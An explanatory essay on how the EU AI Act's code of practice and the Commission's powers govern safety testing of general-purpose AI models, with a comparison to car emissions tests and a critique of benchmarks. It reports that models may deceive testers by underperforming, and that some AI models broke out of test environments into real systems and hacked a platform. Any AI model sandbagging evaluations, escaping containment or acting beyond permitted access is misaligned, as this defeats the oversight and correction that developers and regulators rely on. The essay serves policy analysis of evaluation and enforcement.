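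Independent experts prepared the code with input from companies and other interested groups. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it is an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code does not create a presumption of conformity, and under its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But if the AI Office doubts a signatory's tests for biological risks, the company can at least point to a text that the Commission has already found adequate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that has not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means. Such a provider has to justify its whole approach.

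Signing the code may also reduce a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny. That has not been true for OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories that the Commission is now questioning about their safety tests.

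The European Commission lists 21 full signatories of the code of practice. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company without a model with systemic risk may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, so the list does not show which signatories have such a model.

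### A complaint about the code

A Member of the European Parliament has complained that the code requires less than the Act. The Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy consumption up to date, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The complainant then went to the European Ombudsman, who opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

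The complaint compares the code with the Act itself, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, not with guidelines on the Act, as that entry says. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code and how it would decide whether to approve the code by an implementing act, which would give the code "general validity" in the EU. The inquiry was still open in spring 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

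The case concerns energy, but the same problem could arise with safety tests. If the Safety and Security chapter required less than Article 55, a provider could follow the chapter and still break the law, because a voluntary code cannot change the Act. If the Commission is right about its powers, it could not correct the chapter by itself.

### From a risk to a test

The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must examine, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises:

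- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each one, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, then analyse the risk using model evaluations and other information.

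Suppose a company fears that criminals could use its language model to break into computer networks. In its scenario, someone with little technical skill attacks a hospital. The company could ask the model exam questions about network security, let it attack a simulated hospital network, or compare how far novices get with and without its help. The chapter allows all these methods. It also requires some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can reveal only the dangers its authors thought of.

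The tests must be valid and reproducible. A result does not measure the model's ability if a software bug cuts off half of its attacks. If the simulated network has a security flaw that no real hospital would leave unfixed, the model's success there is weak evidence that it could attack a real hospital.

Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often have to "adopt at least the state of the art". They may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For instance, a model that cannot write a working program would probably not need to be tested in a simulated hospital. Signatories must also evaluate the model throughout its life, not only before release.

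No public authority has chosen the tasks or the scoring rule, so the provider can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new edition of the code. It often must do so, because the code refers to the state of the art.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model can look harmless because its testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, or because it deceived them by performing below its ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, summarises the chapter's rules. Providers must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce both problems, and must match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. They can, for example, give the model more computing time, connect it to software tools, rewrite its instructions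 or train it further for the task.

The number of attempts alone can change the result. In 2025, some developers reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of five attempts. Suppose the company's model has a 10% chance of breaking into the simulated hospital on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. In 50 attempts, it is over 99%.

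Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks an essential skill may fail every time. But a criminal who can keep trying without getting caught cares much more about the second or third figure than about the first. A report that gives only the 10% figure would be accurate but would understate the danger.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A provider does not need outside evaluators for a risk if it has shown that its model is about as safe as another, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

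Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version is important for the hospital test. If the model with its usual safeguards refuses to attack the network, the safeguards may be working, but the evaluators still don't know what would happen if a criminal got around them.

The second exception deserves some suspicion because qualified evaluators are scarce and a provider in a hurry to release a model has little reason to search hard for one. The code also does not say exactly how much access is adequate.

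The AI Office is still working on these questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period, much as an employee would. The AI Office wants proposals on who should qualify, what they should see and what they may publish. It also asks when a company could black out parts of a report and how long it could delay one. An evaluator who finds a serious danger but may not publish it can still tell the company, so limits on publication will mainly affect how much everyone else learns.

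### From a score to a decision

Before testing, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based at least on what the model can do. The company in the example might decide that a model reaches a dangerous tier if it breaks into at least 30% of simulated networks. Its model scores 10% with one attempt per network and 41% with five, so the number of attempts determines whether it reaches that tier.

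The company sets both the tier and the number of attempts, so it has considerable control over the outcome. The elicitation rules limit that control, because real attackers can try more than once. The chapter also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the tests.

If the provider judges the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, shows how a company might write down such rules and assign responsibility for them.

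The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which includes the evaluation results and samples of the model's answers. The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release. The public may see only a summary, which the code requires only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Could public benchmarks supply the evidence?

Running a few well-known benchmarks and sending in the scores would be much cheaper for a provider. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the code such benchmarks cover in *Bench-2-CoP*. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, out of the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies listed in the code. A question could have several labels.

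Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand to check the model's labels. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The benchmarks mostly tested for hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and for unreliable performance. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions were labeled as testing for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. The shares in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

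| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliable performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 76.6% | 24.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 58,492 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 83.0% | 6.9% |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 93.4% | 7.3% |
| Average of the six | | 61.6% | 31.2% |

Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own.

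Prandi and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but the figures match their counts only as shares of all questions. The average also gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700. Most of those MMLU questions are probably not part of its test, which has about 14,000, because the larger total matches the published dataset with its practice questions included.

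Much of the hallucination figure comes from exam questions, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses ignorance with making things up. It also affects their finding that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, because that total adds up the labels for hallucination, bias and three other items. The total can also count a question more than once. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

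Some of the labels are doubtful too. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The experts had checked only 30 questions from that benchmark.

The zeros are more convincing, because a school or university exam is unlikely to test whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer. The expert sample does little to support them, however. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check could not show how well the model recognises such rare questions.

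### What the six benchmarks leave out

Prandi and colleagues conclude that current public benchmarks are insufficient on their own to demonstrate compliance. This is right for the general benchmarks companies publish in their announcements, but less certain for public benchmarks as a whole, because the study excluded some of the most relevant ones. Its survey of five developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these tests are not among the six benchmarks they analysed. Humanity's Last Exam is among the six, although it did not appear in any of the company reports they reviewed.

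The study also left out programming benchmarks. One of these, MLE-bench, is among the candidates for classifying models and gives some evidence on whether a model could do AI research. The count for this capability would probably not have been zero if the study had included MLE-bench.

Providers also run private tests and hire outside experts. Prandi and colleagues mention the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, but argue that work outside a standardised public framework confirms the gap. This is a fair complaint about public accountability, but it does not show that the providers break the law, because the AI Office can receive unpublished results.

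By 2026, developers were publishing findings that exam-style benchmarks could not have produced. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The assessment concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

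The assessment gives direct evidence about loss of control, the area where the six benchmarks were weakest. Its evidence is limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models after its own mistake. The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

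### How much testing is proportionate?

An evaluator could always run one more test, so the law needs some limit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes a way to find that limit. Nine members of the AI Office and two of the JRC wrote it in a personal capacity, so it does not bind the AI Office. The European Commission summarises the paper in *New paper in Science* (2026).

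EU law already requires public measures to be proportionate, and courts examine this in three steps. The paper applies the steps to AI evaluations:

1. **Suitability:** does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. **Necessity:** would a less burdensome test provide comparable information?
3. **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

Suppose 100 models are capable of attacking a hospital. Exam questions would identify 50 of them, at a cost of €5,000 per model tested. A simulated network would identify 85 and cost €100,000 per model. A third test would use the same network and also identify 85, but would require the provider to hand over a complete copy of its model. All three give some information about the risk. The third fails the necessity requirement because it exposes the provider to theft without revealing anything more than the second. The balancing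 step is then to decide whether finding another 35 dangerous models justifies an extra €95,000 per test.

In reality, nobody has 100 models with known dangers on which to measure those detection rates. A test's cost is known, but its informational value is often an expert's guess, which could favour cheap tests. The paper sensibly recommends that researchers who develop evaluations document how effective and burdensome their tests are compared with others. The necessity step is probably the most useful in a dispute, because a provider can object to handing over its model by pointing to a test that doesn't require access to it.

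### When the Commission tests a model

The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on the provider's results. Article 92, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, lets the Commission's AI Office do this after consulting the AI Board. The office can check compliance if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks directly, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

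*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then requests access to the model, it must state its reasons, the technical means of access and a deadline.

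The Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers it runs on, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, such as slowing the model down so much that a long test becomes impossible. However, the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, which gives providers a basis for the kind of argument about necessity that the *Science* paper describes.

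The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, which helps keep the questions out of training data.

### Who performs the work

AI Office staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it. The Commission can choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list or under the EU's procurement rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

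When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert under the regulation. A strict ban would often exclude the people best able to test the most advanced models, because providers hire them as outside evaluators under the code. But an expert who hopes for another contract from a company has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who works for a competitor may have a reason to judge it harshly.

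A provider can object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. That standard is hard to meet, because the provider may know little about the expert's other clients.

### The provider's right to reply

An evaluation can lead to a fine, which can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and the provider can ask for more time.

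Twenty-one days is a short time to repeat a complicated test. For example, if the Commission's experts built a simulated hospital network, the company would first need to find out how the network worked. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, but the Commission may remove confidential parts. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions if they agree not to pass them on.

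This is a reasonable compromise. The Commission could hardly reuse the test tasks if the company's engineers saw them all, but the company needs someone on its side to see them to be able to show if the network had an unrealistic hole or a bug distorted the score. The arrangement still leaves the company dependent on outsiders, who may know the model less well than its own engineers do.

In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it sees initial evidence of an infringement. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

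### When official and provider results differ

Suppose the company reports that its model broke into 10% of the simulated networks, and the Commission's experts report 41%. The regulation contains no rule on which result counts. The Commission weighs the evidence, including the company's reply, and decides. If it imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

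Both results could be correct if the company allowed one attempt per network and the Commission allowed five. They would then dispute which number of attempts matches a real attack, and the company would have to defend its choice under the code's elicitation rules.

When tests disagree about whether a model can do something dangerous, the higher result usually deserves more weight, provided the test was sound. One successful break-in proves that the model can do it, however many other attempts failed. This also applies when the company's own testers found the danger and the Commission's did not. It doesn't apply to tendencies, such as how often a model deceives its users, because a higher rate may come from testers choosing unusually provocative questions.

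A difference between the company's test results and the Commission's does not prove that the company broke the law. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a careful company can miss a danger that someone finds six months later with better tools. The Commission would have to compare the company's methods with those available when the company ran its tests.

### Questions, but no evaluation yet

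The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

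In October the Commission turned to incidents in which an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

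On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not announced any evaluation under Article 92. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. It does not need to open proceedings before testing a model. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have one of the legal grounds for an evaluation.

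Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before placing them on the market. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

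The exemption is a stronger defence for an unreleased model than for one already on the market, because Article 55 clearly covers the latter. A practical objection to penalties is that companies that fear them might run less realistic tests. The Commission could reduce that risk by not penalising providers for alarming behaviour that a test reveals, while still holding them responsible for leaving the test network connected to the internet.

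## What happens when a test in law grows old

Companies that follow the code of practice often have to replace outdated tests, but a test written into a harmonised standard or a legal act is harder to change. The EU had this problem with cars when it kept measuring their fuel use with the same laboratory test long after drivers had stopped getting similar results on the road.

### The laboratory test for cars

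The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a fixed sequence of speeds that a car drove on rollers in a laboratory. The controlled conditions made the results repeatable and comparable. The procedure dated from the 1990s or earlier. In 2009, after about ten years of voluntary self-regulation had brought little progress, the EU set binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. It kept the existing test, so whether a manufacturer owed a penalty now depended on NEDC results.

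In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared the official values with real driving. Most of them worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Their CO2 figures also describe fuel use, because an engine turns nearly all the carbon in its fuel into CO2.

| Year | Official average (g CO2/km) | Estimate for the road (g CO2/km) | Gap |
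|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

On paper, emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre over these years. On the road they fell by 19.

The road estimates rely on fuel records that drivers entered on a German website. These volunteers may not be typical, but a German survey designed to be representative gave similar results. Across all 15 of the study's data sources, which cover about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, the gap grew from 8% to 39%. An earlier edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), put the gap at 42% for 2015. Its exact size is therefore uncertain, but every source shows that it grew.

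Manufacturers had several ways to improve a result without improving the car much. They supplied the figures for air and tyre resistance that laboratories used to set the rollers, and independent testers measured higher resistance than manufacturers had submitted. One estimate attributes more than a third of the gap to these figures, and another attributes more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Air conditioning stayed off during the test, and systems that turn off the engine when the car stops saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

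This put manufacturers that reported realistic values at a disadvantage, because they had to spend more to meet the same limit. By 2017 the average buyer was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied.

The replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Some cars approved under the old test were still on sale in 2019. The EU thus stopped registering new cars on NEDC results about 11 years after the first binding limits, and eight years after the ICCT began to investigate the gap in 2012. It also phased in road tests between 2016 and 2019, but these measured nitrogen oxides, not CO2.

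The new test was a clear improvement. The ICCT (2016) had forecast a gap of about 50% by 2020 under the old test and 30% under the new one. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used data from about 8 million of these cars and reported a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023 for those that run only on petrol or diesel, including hybrids without a plug.

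Plug-in hybrids did much worse. In 2023 their emissions on the road were about five times the official value, mainly because the WLTP assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. The EU plans to adjust that assumption in 2027. It is also working on a mechanism that would tighten a manufacturer's future targets if the gap between its cars' official and real-world emissions grew.

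### How far the comparison goes

AI providers are in much the same position as the carmakers when they know the test in advance, have a financial stake in the result and control some of the conditions. A company that decides how many attempts its model gets at a simulated hospital network has about as much freedom to influence the result as a carmaker that supplied its own figure for tyre resistance.

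Fuel use is much easier to check, however, because a driver needs only petrol receipts. Employers who buy recruitment software see the applicants it selected but seldom learn how the rejected ones would have done in the job, so a gap between test results and real performance could go unnoticed for much longer.

A company may also train a language model on the test questions by accident, whereas carmakers had to deliberately design their cars to do well on the NEDC. AI tests can also lose their value faster. The gap for cars grew by about two percentage points a year, slowly enough that the EU would have had time to act if it had been measuring it.

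The law is more flexible for AI. The NEDC was compulsory, but an AI provider can depart from a harmonised standard if it is willing to lose the presumption of conformity. This flexibility lets companies use a better test, but it doesn't stop others from relying on an easy one.

### What two reviews found

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, examined about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The researchers work at the JRC but were not speaking for the Commission. They started from one influential critique, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant paper they found. They sorted the problems into nine overlapping groups:

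- poor collection, labelling and documentation of the data;
- tests that do not measure what their makers claim;
- neglect of the social and cultural setting;
- narrow coverage, mainly of text and of English;
- commercial and competitive pressure;
- gaming of the results;
- benchmarks that become standard because they are popular;
- AI progress that makes tests too easy;
- risks that nobody yet knows how to test for.

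More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. Because Eriksson and colleagues looked specifically for criticism, their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often it does. One study they cite found that only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the results, a finding especially relevant to legal evidence.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how common the problems are. A search of 46,114 papers from leading conferences for those about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. An AI model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

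| Feature of the benchmark papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| Give evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

On 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. The low figure for statistics is probably the most reliable, because a reader can easily see whether a paper reports a margin of error. It is also the most worrying for an authority, which may have to decide whether a score of 91% really exceeds a threshold of 90%.

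### Three faults and their remedies

A benchmark can be useless as evidence because it never measured the right thing, because its questions leaked into training data, or because models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Each fault needs a different remedy, so a standards committee that confuses them could spend years on the wrong remedy.

Eriksson and colleagues give a medical example of a test that measured the wrong thing. A program appeared good at recognising collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with the condition also showed the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and the program had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images.

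The recruitment company's benchmark may have a similar fault. It uses recruiters' past judgements as the correct answers, so if the recruiters undervalued older applicants, software that does the same will score higher. Adding another 5,000 applications marked by the same recruiters would not fix this. The company needs a different test, such as one that uses independent assessments of what applicants can do.

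Leaked questions are easier to deal with, because the company can keep the method and replace the questions. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. The recruitment company used a public collection of applications, so any language model in its software may have been trained on them. If the software scored 94% on the public collection but 80% on new applications of the same kind, the company should report the 80%.

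Saturation is harder to define. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 language benchmarks by comparing the best model's score with the fifth best. They divide the difference by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. If R is the result, the saturation index is

**S = e^(−R²)**

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference becomes clearer. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

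The count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions, which is meant to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth best scores 92%. The formula treats the 400 questions as 20, which gives a standard error of 7.8 percentage points and an index of 0.86, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 400 questions counted, the standard error is 1.7 points and the index is only 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but more than four fifths moved to another of the study's five levels of saturation. The index also doesn't distinguish leading models that are equally good from ones that are equally bad. The result is good evidence that many young benchmarks no longer separate the best models clearly, but the figure of "nearly half"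 depends too much on the formula to be put in a law.

How to handle a saturated benchmark depends on its legal use. A benchmark used to identify the most capable models has to separate them from the rest, so it needs harder questions once it is saturated. A test of minimum quality doesn't need harder questions just because every product passes. If every melanoma detector on the market passed a valid test, that would be a good result, and the test would still identify a new detector that fell below the minimum. A standard that automatically retired saturated tests could therefore remove some of its most useful ones.

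An authority should therefore check first for poor validity and leaked questions, since either can produce near-perfect scores that look like saturation. If the questions have leaked, harder ones will help only until those leak too.

### How a cited standard changes

Standards bodies usually correct a standard by publishing a new edition. Because the Commission cites a particular edition, the new one gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too. The Commission can keep the old reference alongside the new one for a transition period to give companies time to adapt. This is fair to a company halfway through an assessment, but it lets an outdated test keep its legal effect for a while after its replacement is ready.

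A dated reference inside the standard can also keep an old edition of the cited document in use, as could happen with the draft on language metrics. An undated reference would follow the newest edition, but a committee could then change the requirements for the presumption of conformity without a new check by the Commission.

The main safeguards are in Regulation 1025/2012 (current text on EUR-Lex). Under Article 10(6), the Commission must cite a harmonised standard "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover.

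Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection to a standard that falls short of those requirements. It must explain its reasons in detail. The Commission consults a committee or other experts and then has three options:

- cite the standard, or keep an existing citation;
- do so with a restriction, for example excluding a clause on an outdated metric;
- refuse the citation, or withdraw an existing one.

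The European Commission informs the standards body of its decision on an objection to a standard, and can ask the body to revise the standard. It publishes these decisions on its *Notification system* page.

Researchers, consumer groups and rival companies cannot start this procedure, even if they prove that a benchmark has leaked. They have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

A bad standard is also easier to stop before citation than afterwards. Before citation, the committee of member states only advises the Commission. Once the standard is cited, the Commission must use the examination procedure to restrict or withdraw it, and a large enough majority of member states can block the decision. The regulation sets no deadline for either decision.

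Withdrawing a standard removes the presumption of conformity but does not make a system illegal. Companies that had used the standard to assess their own face recognition software could need a notified body next time. If notified bodies are scarce, the Commission may hesitate to withdraw even a standard with a poor test. Restricting the standard would often be better, because it would limit the outside assessment to the part in doubt.

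### Years for a standard, months for a benchmark

European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal aims to reduce this to four.

| Process or test | Time |
|---|---|
| Replacing the NEDC, from the first CO2 limits | 11 years |
| Average European standard | 6 years |
| Average under the Commission's proposal | 4 years |
| EN 18286, from public enquiry to citation | 349 days |
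| Formal objection | no deadline |
| Young benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues | 42.9% saturated at under 2 years old |

Suppose a committee chooses a benchmark that will be useful for two years. If it chooses at the start of a project of average length, the benchmark will have been useless for four years when the standard appears, or for two years if the project meets the Commission's four-year target. If the committee waits until the enquiry and then moves as fast as the work on EN 18286 did, the benchmark will have about one useful year left. SWE-bench Verified lasted about two years at most before OpenAI said it had lost its value.

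The comparison is less worrying for tests that only check a minimum, because these can stay useful long after the best systems pass them easily. Ageing is a serious problem mainly for standards that specify a public dataset, and a mild one for standards that specify how to calculate sensitivity.

Among the faults of the present system, Adach also lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The proposal is still under discussion. On 3 December 2026 the small business organisation SBS and two partners published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*. They support the proposal's aims but want small firms to have stronger representation. Shorter deadlines could make that harder, since a firm with ten employees cannot easily send someone to more meetings in less time.

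### Comparable evidence or frozen methods?

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) defend standards by arguing that without them, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across providers. But they admit that evaluation practice is immature, that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and that small changes in the data can greatly reduce a system's performance.

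One proposed solution is for general standards to regulate methods and documentation, while separate profiles for each sector set thresholds. A profile for clinical software could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates. This would address the problem of a melanoma detector whose positive results are usually right in a specialist clinic but usually wrong among the general public, where melanoma is rarer.

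Bisconti and Galisai also propose a practical definition of reproducibility. Testers would check that measured properties, such as the error rate, stay stable when they vary the conditions in a controlled way. They would not require identical outputs, because modern AI can give different answers to the same question. Providers would supply the software environment for the test so that others could rerun it.

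The case against early citation is that it can make a weak method permanent. Eriksson and colleagues describe how popular benchmarks favour the kinds of AI that score well on them and create "path dependencies", in which researchers keep using a benchmark because others do. A study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority became widely used, so a better test can easily go unnoticed. Citation would add a legal reason to keep using the old test, because a provider that switched to a better one would lose the presumption of conformity.

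The experience with cars supports the critics more than Bisconti and Galisai. Every manufacturer used the NEDC, so the results looked comparable. But some exploited its tolerances more than others, and a buyer could not tell whether a car with a lower official value used less fuel on the road. A common test produces comparable evidence only if companies have little room to adjust the test conditions and someone checks the results against real use.

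The objection is much weaker against a standard that names no test. Requiring a confidence interval or a separate result for each group of users can hardly lock anyone into a bad benchmark. Bisconti and Galisai's general standards would mostly be rules of this kind, and the Commission could reasonably cite them early. Their sector profiles would risk freezing because they would contain the numbers. The profiles should therefore come later, starting with uses such as melanoma detection, where doctors already have ways to establish the right answer.

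### Keeping legal tests up to date

Process standards such as EN 18286 are the best starting point, because providers can change their tests without waiting for a new edition of the standard. Eriksson and colleagues similarly see no clear need for standard metrics but want standard methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy. They also warn against treating frequent citation as a reason to trust a benchmark, which counts against the proposal to use citations in selecting benchmarks for classifying general-purpose models.

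Bean and colleagues' checklist could supply much of the text. It would require the recruitment company to define "suitable", justify using recruiters' past judgements to measure it, keep some applications unseen, report the uncertainty and analyse the software's mistakes. A company could still do these things badly, and an authority would need staff able to recognise when it had. Two companies could also follow the process and produce results that employers could not compare.

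Sealed test sets make results more comparable if an independent laboratory uses the same hidden questions for every product. They protect well against leaks, as NIST's face recognition tests show, but they do not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. They may make that fault harder to find, because outsiders cannot inspect the questions. The laboratory should therefore publish its method and some sample questions, and let independent experts see the rest.

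Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation. Their evidence is thin, since only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The conclusion is still plausible, because models can get better at a task without seeing the test questions. A private test also needs new questions from time to time, because developers can learn about it from repeated results.

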